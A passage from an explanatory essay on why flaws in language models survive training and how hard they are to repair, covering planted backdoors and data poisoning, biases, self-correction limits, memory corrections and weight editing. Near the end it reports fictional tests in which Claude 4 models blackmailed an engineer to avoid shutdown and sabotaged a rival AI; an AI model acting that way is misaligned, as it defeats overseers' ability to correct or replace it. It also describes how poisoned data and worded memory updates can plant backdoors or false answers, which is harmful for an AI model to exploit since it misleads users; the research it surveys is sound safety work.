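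When the researchers prompted both models with the openings of original training documents, the share of outputs that copied at least 50 consecutive tokens from the original data fell from 13.6% before further training to 11.4% after it. When the prompt was a single common English word, the share fell from 10.9% to 6.5%. With no prompt, the further-trained model mostly wrote Danish and copied such passages in only 1.9% of outputs, but one English word was enough to bring much of the old text back. Further training had partly changed which text the model produced by default without erasing the rest.

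The fading was modest for so much training, though the 30 billion tokens were only 1.5% of what Comma had already seen. The original data in the mixture probably refreshed some of the memories, so training on entirely new text might have erased more. Barmina and colleagues studied only models without post-training, and copying a passage differs from acting on a planted rule.

Training aimed at the flaw works much better. It nearly eliminated the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia and the harmful-request backdoor of Sanderson and colleagues. Safety training apparently did the same in Zhang and colleagues' models. In all three cases, the clean data showed good behaviour in situations close to the one the attacker had targeted. By contrast, the backdoor in Hu's agents survived training on clean data that did not address it.

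Coverage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Sleeper Agents* found that safety training failed to remove backdoors planted by fine-tuning. The amount and form of the malicious training presumably matter too. But coverage does explain why it is so important that the developer knows about a flaw. A few hundred well-chosen examples can remove a flaw the developer has identified, but an unknown one may remain largely intact after billions of tokens of unrelated text.

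### Biases that nobody planted

Accidental biases could be easier to remove than backdoors because they need no trigger, so ordinary training examples bring them out more often, and because developers know to look for the common ones. They could also be harder to remove, because the training data that supports them may be spread over millions of documents.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked social stereotypes across more than 780 checkpoints of models with up to 13 billion weights. For pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype, they counted how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the rise in this preference came within the first 7% of pretraining, and the preference then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training.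 The preference was stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training data.

The researchers also examined the internal signals of three pairs of pretrained and post-trained models, each with between 1 and 1.5 billion weights. They disturbed a model's preference between the two sentences by disrupting its processing of the word for the social group, then restored individual signals to see which ones brought the preference back. Signals copied from the pretrained model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own signals did. Post-training had kept the mechanism behind the stereotype and changed only its strength, in no consistent direction. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

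These measurements concern the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made sentences, not the answers users see. A model could assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence but have learned not to write it. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering test, but smaller models tended to favour particular answer letters, which made the scores unreliable. Scores also depended on more than the training data. Among ten models that differed only in their random seed, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

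Swapping the fine-tuning data is a more direct way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction datasets as well as their own. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which irrelevant wording changes a decision. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means no grouping, grouping the models by base scored 0.10 and by fine-tuning data 0.03.

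Both scores are low, so a model's origin explains only part of its pattern of biases. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than the data. Fine-tuning also mattered. On one measure of how prior beliefs distort the judgement of arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero, but after their original fine-tuning OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the fine-tuning data was swapped, most versions of each model still shifted in the same direction as before. Pretraining apparently left a tendency that became visible only after fine-tuning, much like the backdoor that emerged when Hu's models learned to chat.

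Post-training can visibly change a bias without removing it. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted OLMo 3 7B at four successive stages of training to write about people in 15 occupations. The prompts did not state the people's gender. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as in the pretrained model, 2.77 times as high after preference training and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. If half of the pretrained model's characters had been women, the last figure would mean that 76% were women after reinforcement learning.

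The occupational stereotypes persisted despite this shift. The model was still most likely to write about secretaries and nurses as women, and least likely to do so for carpenters and mechanics. The resulting model wrote about women more often than US employment statistics would suggest in most occupations, but not in the most male-dominated ones. The fine-tuning data do not explain the change, since female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Part of the first increase may come from the test itself, because the pretrained model needed a differently worded prompt, but the later increases can't, since the prompts after that were the same. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar pattern in an earlier OLMo model. According to Gadhia and colleagues' summary of that paper, instruction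 tuning reduced some of the imbalance between men and women but preserved the occupational stereotypes.

For accidental factual errors, the clearest example is "vegetative electron microscopy", which was still in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 after their developers' post-training.

### When post-training creates or reverses a flaw

Some biases in a released model develop mainly during post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines models that change their answers to follow a hint, such as an answer the user suggests. Pretrained models almost never did this, but they contained a faint internal trace of the tendency, which post-training amplified three- to fivefold.

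*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a bias towards harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct to preference training. The bias was absent after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, then rose sharply at this stage and mostly stayed at that level. A sister model went through the same sequence of stages but never acquired the bias. Its preference data ranked the quality of reasoning, whereas the first model's data ranked chat responses. Errors that enter this late have a good chance of lasting because little training remains to remove them.

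Bad pretraining data can have the opposite of the expected effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data that portrayed AI systems in different ways. Each test offered two actions, one of which involved something like deception or seeking power. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time in the main set of scenarios. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

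All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The benefit of the good examples lasted. With a system prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of a behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm outlasted post-training. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the reversal suggests that a flaw that is worse after pretraining will not necessarily be worse on release.

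### From small models to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Hu's results suggest the problem may be worse in larger models. With the ordinary trigger, the final share of requests with at least one success in 32 tries rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The single-try rate rose from 0.7% to 10.9% and 50.9%. But three sizes are too few to support a confident forecast, and results varied widely between runs of the same size. For the middle size, the 32-try share ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size for only one of their four planted behaviours.

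The biggest uncertainty is how much poisoned data an attack needs. If an attack on a frontier model needs the same percentage as Hu and colleagues' main experiment, 0.1%, then poisoning an 11-trillion-token dataset would take about 55 million short documents. If it needs the same number of documents, as Souly and colleagues found for simpler behaviours, 500,000 would be enough. Hu and colleagues always used datasets of the same size, so their experiment cannot show which is right.

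Commercial post-training also covers much more than 200 command-line tasks, and it increasingly follows an intermediate stage of training on high-quality data, a stage Hu's models did not have. By the argument above, wider coverage should catch more flaws. It should help most with common biases, which developers can anticipate, and least with a backdoor whose trigger they have no reason to include in the training data, so results for stereotypes are a poor guide to backdoors, and vice versa.

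Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could test whether flaws survive training by planting harmless backdoors in a large pretraining run, at several doses, and checking which remain in the finished model.

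## What a deployed model can correct by itself

The third premise is that a released model does not find and fix the errors caused by flaws that survive training. If it did, those flaws would matter less. A model can revise an answer within a conversation, and the software around it can save a note that improves later conversations. Both can be called self-correction, but removing the error itself requires changing the weights, which a frozen model cannot do.

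A frozen model can make two kinds of correction, and much depends on whether the evidence of a mistake comes from the model rechecking its own answer or from outside, such as a failed test or a user's objection.

### Why a second look can miss the same error

A second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a model gets 100 answers wrong, 40 of them because of a false belief that the checker shares, and each check misses all 40 of those plus a random 10% of the rest. The first check leaves 46 errors and the second leaves about 41, nearly all of them due to the shared belief. If each check instead missed a random 10% of all the errors, only about 1 would remain after two checks.

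A model that checks its own answers is likely to miss errors it learned in training, because the same weights produce both the answer and the check. If flawed training data made a wrong date the most probable one, the model will probably still mark it as correct on review.

Contradictions can expose some errors without outside evidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* pairs opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts only the false claim is consistent, so this test cannot find its error.

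### Self-correction without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model reviews its answer with no outside feedback. Each model answered a question, criticised its answer and then answered again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

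Earlier researchers had reported gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%, because it could no longer replace a right answer with a wrong one. A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, and that large-scale fine-tuning can also make it possible.

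Newer models do better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers, again without tools or feedback. One task was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Another task was answering expert-level multiple-choice questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

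| Model | Satisfiability: first answer | Satisfiability: revised | Expert questions: first answer | Expert questions: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (a different version for each task) | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

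On satisfiability problems, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. It was riskier on other tasks. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it was to verify answers to each type of reasoning question, and these ratings correlated with the gain from revision (0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Revision barely helped or did harm on tasks such as recommending a film, where there was little to verify or reason through.

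The claim in Huang's title is therefore no longer true in general. But a satisfiability puzzle contains everything needed to check a solution. A question about a historical date does not, so a model whose training data contained the wrong date has nothing in the question to check its answer against.

### Errors that a model misses only in its own work

Models sometimes overlook a mistake in their own answer that they would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors either into the user's message or into the model's own answer and measured how often the model still reached the right result:

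blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own answer) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its correction rate when the same errors appear in its own answer instead of a user's message. A drop from 80% to 28%, for example, is a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge to correct the errors but did not use it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data that rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

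Models' success at correcting inserted errors is encouraging, but a locked-in error is one that the model produces itself. When Tsui hid the source of errors that models had made on their own by moving them into the user's message, the models still caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats these figures as a minimum for how many errors the models had the knowledge to catch, since they may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a fresh session, where the text no longer appears as its own. That might remove the blind spot, but the new session still uses the same weights.

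A checker appears to be more lenient when it has the same weights as the model that produced the answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on checking answers to questions about medical images. After adjustment for each checker's general leniency and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a checker accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for all six models when the answer was its own. A checker that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

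*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares small models checking their own solutions with a stronger model checking them. The small models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, attempted each mathematics problem four times. When the attempts disagreed, a checker looked for a sound solution among them, and if it found none, the most common answer stood. When the small models did the checking, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 percentage points lower than with a simple majority vote. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checked the same solutions with the same instructions, accuracy was 3.5 to 5.9 points above the majority vote.

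The reason is how little the models' approval of their own work revealed. On school mathematics problems, they approved right answers only 1.6 times as often as wrong ones, while the outside checker approved them 47.5 times as often. Bayes' rule shows what this means for an answer that only one of the four attempts reached:

odds after approval = odds before approval × (approval rate for right answers / approval rate for wrong answers)

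These answers were right 9.7% of the time. Those approved by the model that wrote them were right about 15% of the time, and those approved by the outside checker were right about 84% of the time.

In one problem, a worker earned $4 for each mowing after the first four. The small model quoted this condition word for word and then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing. The outside checker was also much larger and had reasoning training, so Agrawal and colleagues can't say how much of its advantage came from independence and how much from being better at mathematics.

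### Asking a different model

A second model has different weights but may have learned the same falsehoods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, as did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted any wrong answer they would have given themselves.

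Choosing a checker from another model family helps little, if at all. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested 15 open models with classifiers that read their internal signals. By one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

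Adding more models has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether better ways of combining votes would improve a panel of nine leading models. Even with access to the correct answers, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and that of nine independent judges.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.3% of problems. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it is based on so few shared failures (the 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%), and mistakes in the benchmark's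 answer key could account for some of them.

Models can also be highly confident in errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test in which four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed 6 of 46 difficult science questions. When models from the two companies chose the same wrong option, they tended to be highly confident in it.

### Evidence from outside the weights

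Many current products let a model use outside evidence, as well as its own review, to correct its answers. An agent can search the web, run the code it has written, read the error message and try again. Test results come from running the program, so they can reveal an error that every copy of the model would miss.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, gave ten agents tasks to complete by typing commands on a computer, then compared each agent's first complete solution with its final one. The agents tested their work 99.5% of the time. The share of correct solutions rose by 25.4 percentage points on average between the first and final versions, and by at least 14.6 points for every agent. When an agent's own checks reported an error, the error was real 92.7% of the time.

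Those results seriously challenge the third premise. All ten agents repaired some of their own mistakes with no developer involved, and they could do so again with the same frozen weights. However, their checks caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.4% of those, or about 30% of all wrong first solutions. When the checks found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time. The agents wrote or chose their own tests, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both the solution and the test.

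A user's objection can supply evidence that the model lacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without feedback on 1,000 naturally occurring examples. A large model resolved 70% of the problems without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model resolved 26% and 53%. But *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models resist outside feedback. It ruled out the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations. Changing how the models sampled their answers brought only modest improvements.

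*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) shows that training can make even small models much better at checking their own solutions. That training changes the weights, so it helps the next version but not the one already released.

### Which errors outside evidence can reach

How much outside evidence can help depends on the error.

| Error | What could expose it | Why it may still survive |
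|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact on a well-documented subject | A search | The model may not search if it is confident |
| Faulty code | Running a test | The test may not cover the fault |
| Widely repeated falsehood | An expert source | A search may return the same falsehood |
| Skewed judgement | A comparison across many cases | No single case looks wrong |
| Backdoor | An input that contains the trigger | Nobody testing the model knows the trigger |

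A deployed model can correct itself most easily on facts and code. A model that would misstate an obscure person's birthday from memory can find the date in an obituary. But something has to prompt the search, and systematic errors often give no sign that anything is wrong. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the checker examined a problem only if the four attempts at it disagreed. On the hardest set of problems, 46.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and the checker examined none of these.

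Search results can repeat the error if they come from the same web pages as the training data. Before 2022, someone who looked up "vegetative electron microscopy" could have found published papers that used the phrase and almost nothing that called it a mistake. The same search now finds articles that explain the error. Searching can therefore correct a falsehood once someone has written about the mistake, but an error that nobody disputes may go undetected.

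A skewed judgement is harder to expose because there may be no correct answer to look up. The hospital program that ranked patients by cost gave each patient a plausible score, and researchers found the bias only by comparing thousands of Black and White patients. A model that answers one user at a time never makes that comparison. It could assess one group slightly more harshly for months, and no individual user would see a reason to object.

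Backdoors defeat self-testing for a different reason. An agent's tests check whether it completed the task, so they could pass even if a planted command ran alongside a correct solution. The backdoor produces nothing for tests to detect when its trigger is absent, and when the trigger is present, the agent with the backdoor in its weights still decides what to test.

The third premise is therefore too strong as a general claim about outputs. A frozen model with good tools can correct many errors that leave evidence outside its weights. The premise holds much better for skewed judgements, backdoors and falsehoods that nobody has challenged, which include many of the worst flaws described so far.

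### Carrying a correction into later conversations

A successful correction is most useful if the user doesn't have to repeat it. *Decision Context* (2026) gives the example of a security analyst who tells an agent to check access policies before network settings. The agent improves as such corrections accumulate in a session. A developer could copy them into the agent's permanent instructions, but according to the paper, most are never copied. Many also apply only in certain situations. An agent can recall a note perfectly and still not act on it, so the paper's benchmark of 71 scenarios tests whether an agent applies a stored correction to a new subject.

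Notes can also introduce new errors. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the long-term memory of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information 86% to 100% of the time. An agent could suggest a wrong date, receive no reply and later treat the date as confirmed by the user.

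Even an accurate correction may have no effect if the model also sees an older account. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, studied systems that save a model's processed form of a long text so the model doesn't have to reread the text for every question. When a fact changes, the operator can either rebuild this memory or keep it and add a correction beside it.

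Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model received a text of about 6,000 tokens containing one outdated fact, along with a sentence that corrected it. Each question required combining two facts. Shepard kept only questions the model answered correctly from an updated text and wrongly from the outdated one, so a model that always used the correction would have scored 100%.

With a single correction, the model scored about 34%. The score was almost the same whether the model read the outdated text afresh or used a saved version with the correction written into it. When the relevant correction was one of 512 updates, the score fell to 9%, and the model gave the outdated answer 64% of the time. Sentences of similar length that corrected nothing lowered the score much less, so the main problem was competition from other updates. A search that selected the most relevant updates raised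 the score to only 23.5%.

The wording of the correction mattered far more than how the system delivered it. When a correction repeated the question and labelled the new answer as a verified finding, the model used that answer 92.4% of the time. It used the new answer 44.4% of the time when the correction was a bare statement of the new fact, and 10.6% of the time when the correction was a labelled value that didn't mention the question.

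Shepard then put a false answer of the right type into the most effective wording. The model adopted it 87.7% of the time, compared with 0.9% without an update. Shepard concludes that the model was complying with text that named the question, without assessing whether the text was true. The outdated text did not contain the current answer either, so the model was choosing between two wrong values, with nothing in the text to show directly that they were wrong. The result still shows that the wording that makes true corrections effective also makes false ones effective, and someone who can write to the memory could exploit this.

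The same pattern appeared in more realistic material. On patient records, corrections that named the question raised accuracy on outdated facts from 10.5% to 65.5% in the main run, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. These corrections also worked with cartridges, a compressed form of memory that the operator trains in advance. The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. A brief check with Qwen3-8B found the same effect of wording but higher scores overall, and more capable models may use corrections better. The outdated facts were in the text rather than in the weights, so the experiments show how unreliable a correction can be but don't measure how well it overrides a belief from training.

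### What other users receive

Even a perfect correction that the software saves as a note helps only where the software uses that note, which is usually in one person's account. *TellOnce* (2026), which tests whether coding agents learn from being corrected once, starts each user with an empty memory. Keeping memories separate makes sense because one person's notes may be private, mistaken or malicious, but it also means that other users don't benefit from the correction.

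In the earlier example, an error that affected 1 query in 100,000 produced 10,000 wrong outputs a day. If users notice and correct a tenth of them, 9,000 conversations a day still end with the wrong answer. Saved notes may keep the users who made corrections from getting the same error again, but a new user who asks the same question the next day is just as likely to get the wrong answer.

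## Repairing a released model from outside

Unlike a user's correction, which helps one account, a developer's repair can change what everyone receives. The fourth premise is that such repairs are partial. How much they fix depends on the tool and on whether anyone has noticed the error.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a convenient example for illustrating these tools because researchers have traced its origin and anyone can check whether an answer contains it. The table lists seven ways a developer could try to stop a model from writing it.

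| Tool | What the developer does | Speed | Reach | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instruction | Tells the model before each conversation that the technique does not exist | Hours | Conversations that contain the instruction | The model may ignore it or apply it too widely |
| Output filter | Blocks answers that contain the phrase | Hours for a word list, longer for a trained classifier | Answers that pass through the filter | It blocks warnings about the phrase and misses variants |
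| Retrieval | Adds a correct document to the input | Fast once a search system exists | Questions that bring up the document | The model may not search, or may ignore the result |
| Weight editing | Computes a small change to selected weights | Minutes per edit, plus testing | The edited fact and some rewordings | Unrelated facts can change, and many edits can damage general ability |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to cancel the influence of bad documents | Faster than full retraining | The effects of the documents the developer has found | Accuracy can fall, and undiscovered documents keep their influence |
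| Targeted fine-tuning | Trains the model on examples of the right behaviour | Under an hour for a small model, plus testing | Cases like the examples, sometimes others | It can fix the test and leave the wider problem |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back into service | About a day | Everyone who uses the product | The earlier version may have the same error |

Weight editing, unlearning and fine-tuning change a model's weights, so strictly speaking they create a new version. They still count as repairs here because a developer can apply them to a finished model without repeating its training.

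Rollback would be useless against this error. Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase in models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, so a developer would have to return to a model like GPT-2 to get rid of it.

### Instructions, filters and retrieval

A system instruction is text that the developer places ahead of the user's first message. The model reads it in every conversation, so a new line can take effect for millions of people within hours. But a company that builds a product on the model usually writes its own instructions, so it would have to learn of the error and add the line itself. A developer who wrote a line for every known error might also find that the model used each one less often. In Shepard's experiments, a small model used a correction much less often when it was one of 512 than when it stood alone.

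An output filter checks the finished answer. A rule that searches for the exact name of a nonexistent technique would be quick to write, but it would miss the same mistake in another language and block an answer that warns a student that the technique doesn't exist. A trained classifier could handle such cases better, but like any guard model, it would block some correct answers and miss some errors. The developer also has to decide what happens after a block. Asking the model to try again works well for random slips, but a systematic error is likely to come back.

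Retrieval gives a model the right information but relies on the model to use it. A related method, SERAC, keeps a list of corrected facts outside the model and overrides the model's answer when a question involves one of them. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), the researcher Eric Mitchell compared SERAC to a notebook of corrections in a student's back pocket. He expected 10,000 separate notes to interfere with each other less than 10,000 changes to the weights would.

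A notebook of corrections works best when the question names the subject of the correction. A question about what vegetative electron microscopy is would probably bring up the right note. If someone asks for help with the methods section of a biology paper, nothing in the request would lead the software to look up that note, and the phrase could still appear in the draft.

### How weight editing works

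Weight editing suits facts about a particular subject, such as a person's birthplace. Suppose a model says that a certain scientist was born in Vienna when the right answer is Prague. A much-studied method called ROME would correct this in four steps:

1. The developer runs the model on a sentence about the scientist's birthplace and disrupts the internal signals for the name until "Vienna" is no longer the likely answer. Restoring the original signals one layer at a time reveals which layers carry the fact.
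2. In one of those layers, the developer treats a matrix of weights, W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers k\* (the key) represents the scientist, and the product Wk\* carries what the model recalls about them.
3. The developer searches for a replacement, v\*, that makes the model answer "Prague".
4. The developer changes the matrix so that the key k\* leads to v\*:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ

The list u satisfies uᵀk\* = 1, so multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The developer also chooses u to make uᵀk as small as possible for the keys k of other subjects. But uᵀk is rarely zero, so what the model recalls about another subject shifts by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by uᵀk.

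Suppose each edit moves some unrelated fact by 1% of a full correction. One edit does no visible harm. If 10,000 edits push in random directions, their combined effect grows with the square root of their number, to about 100 times 1%, so the unrelated fact moves as far as a deliberate edit would move it. If the edits all push the same way, 100 are enough. Real edits differ in size and are not independent, but the arithmetic shows why a method can pass a test with one correction and fail after thousands.

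Other methods start from ordinary fine-tuning. Mitchell's team built MEND, which takes the gradient for a new fact and filters it so that only some of the weights change. If the change is too small, the model gives the new answer only to one exact wording of the question, and if it is too large, the model also gives that answer to other questions where it is incorrect. In Mitchell's example, a model that learns that Rishi Sunak is prime minister of the United Kingdom also names him as prime minister of India.

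### What edits break

Editing one fact in a model may not correct the facts that follow from it. A model edited to say that Sunak is prime minister should also give the right answer when asked about the prime minister's wife. According to Mitchell, MEND did not handle such questions very well, and SERAC handled them better but still far from perfectly.

Later tests found both problems, with edits failing to carry through to related answers and damaging unrelated ones. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on questions that depend on the edited knowledge and on questions that the edit should not affect. After editing with ROME, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the dependent questions rose from 7.08 to 17.38, but its score on the unrelated ones fell from 56.73 to 23.39. On the older Llama 2 7B, both scores fell. A developer who checked only whether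 the model gave the new answer would have missed most of these effects.

The damage grows when corrections arrive one after another, as they do when users report errors. All the methods in that comparison declined over long sequences, though some lasted longer than others. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces a method for changing several facts about the same subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, its overall score was 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits and 59.2% after 40. On a Qwen model of similar size, the score was still 64.9% after 40. Earlier work summarised in *KLOD* (2026) found that repeated editing can make models forget previous edits and weaken their reasoning and question answering.

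Calculating all the edits together works much better than making them one after another. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B remained usable after 10,000 edits in one batch, while editing performance was far worse when the same number were made in sequence. A developer could therefore keep the original weights and recompute the whole batch whenever a new error comes in, though this takes more computation each time.

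Sequential editing is improving too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the few directions in which its weight matrices act most strongly, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Their method, REVIVE, protects these directions and substantially preserved general abilities in tests with up to 20,000 edits. One method may therefore fail at forty corrections while another manages 20,000, but most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights and facts with one short answer. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a less natural target, because the developer would have to remove a habit of putting certain words together rather than replace a wrong fact such as a birthplace.

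### Unlearning bad data

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training documents, ideally leaving a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without them. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang and to privacy laws that let people demand the erasure of their data. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) were among the researchers who extended unlearning beyond privacy to attacks on models.

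A simple form of unlearning reverses the training step. For a bad document x, the developer updates the weights by

new θ = θ + η ∇L(x)

so the loss on that document rises instead of falling. This differs from never having trained on the document. Many later training steps started from weights that the document had already influenced, and one reversed step at the end does not undo them. A large reversal can also damage things the document shares with good ones, such as ordinary scientific vocabulary.

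*MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on models that classify small images and found that the methods did not always repair a model, even when its owner already knew which training data were poisoned. When an attacker had mislabelled 2,500 of the training images, one method removed their influence without a serious loss of accuracy, but it could not preserve accuracy when the number rose to 5,000. Results against backdoors varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack.

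Owners rarely have a complete list of the poisoned data. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed an unlearning method for cases in which the owner has found only part of it. Their method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. They also point out that even retraining from scratch fails if the undiscovered poison stays in the data.

For "vegetative electron microscopy", a text search would find most of the documents to unlearn. The developer would have to exclude articles that debunk the phrase, as when cleaning the training data. Unlearning is much less suited to a skewed judgement, which may not come from any particular documents.

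### Targeted fine-tuning

In targeted fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of the right behaviour. A few hundred passages that use "scanning electron microscopy" in the right place might be enough to correct the microscope phrase, since Souly and colleagues weakened a known backdoor with no more than that. Broader faults are harder to fix because the developer has to guess which situations the examples should cover.

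*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to repair such a flaw. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down or sabotaged a competing AI's work. The researchers attribute this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations with a user, but the tests had the model act as an agent with tools.

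The obvious repair was to train the model on cases like the tests. Training on about 10,000 examples in which it declined to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the model's ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the test no longer detects a fault the model still has.

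Training on examples that looked nothing like the tests worked better. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens of such conversations improved test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on a separate audit. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the documents did not mention the test situations.

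Two of Anthropic's models show the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases similar to the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in them. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

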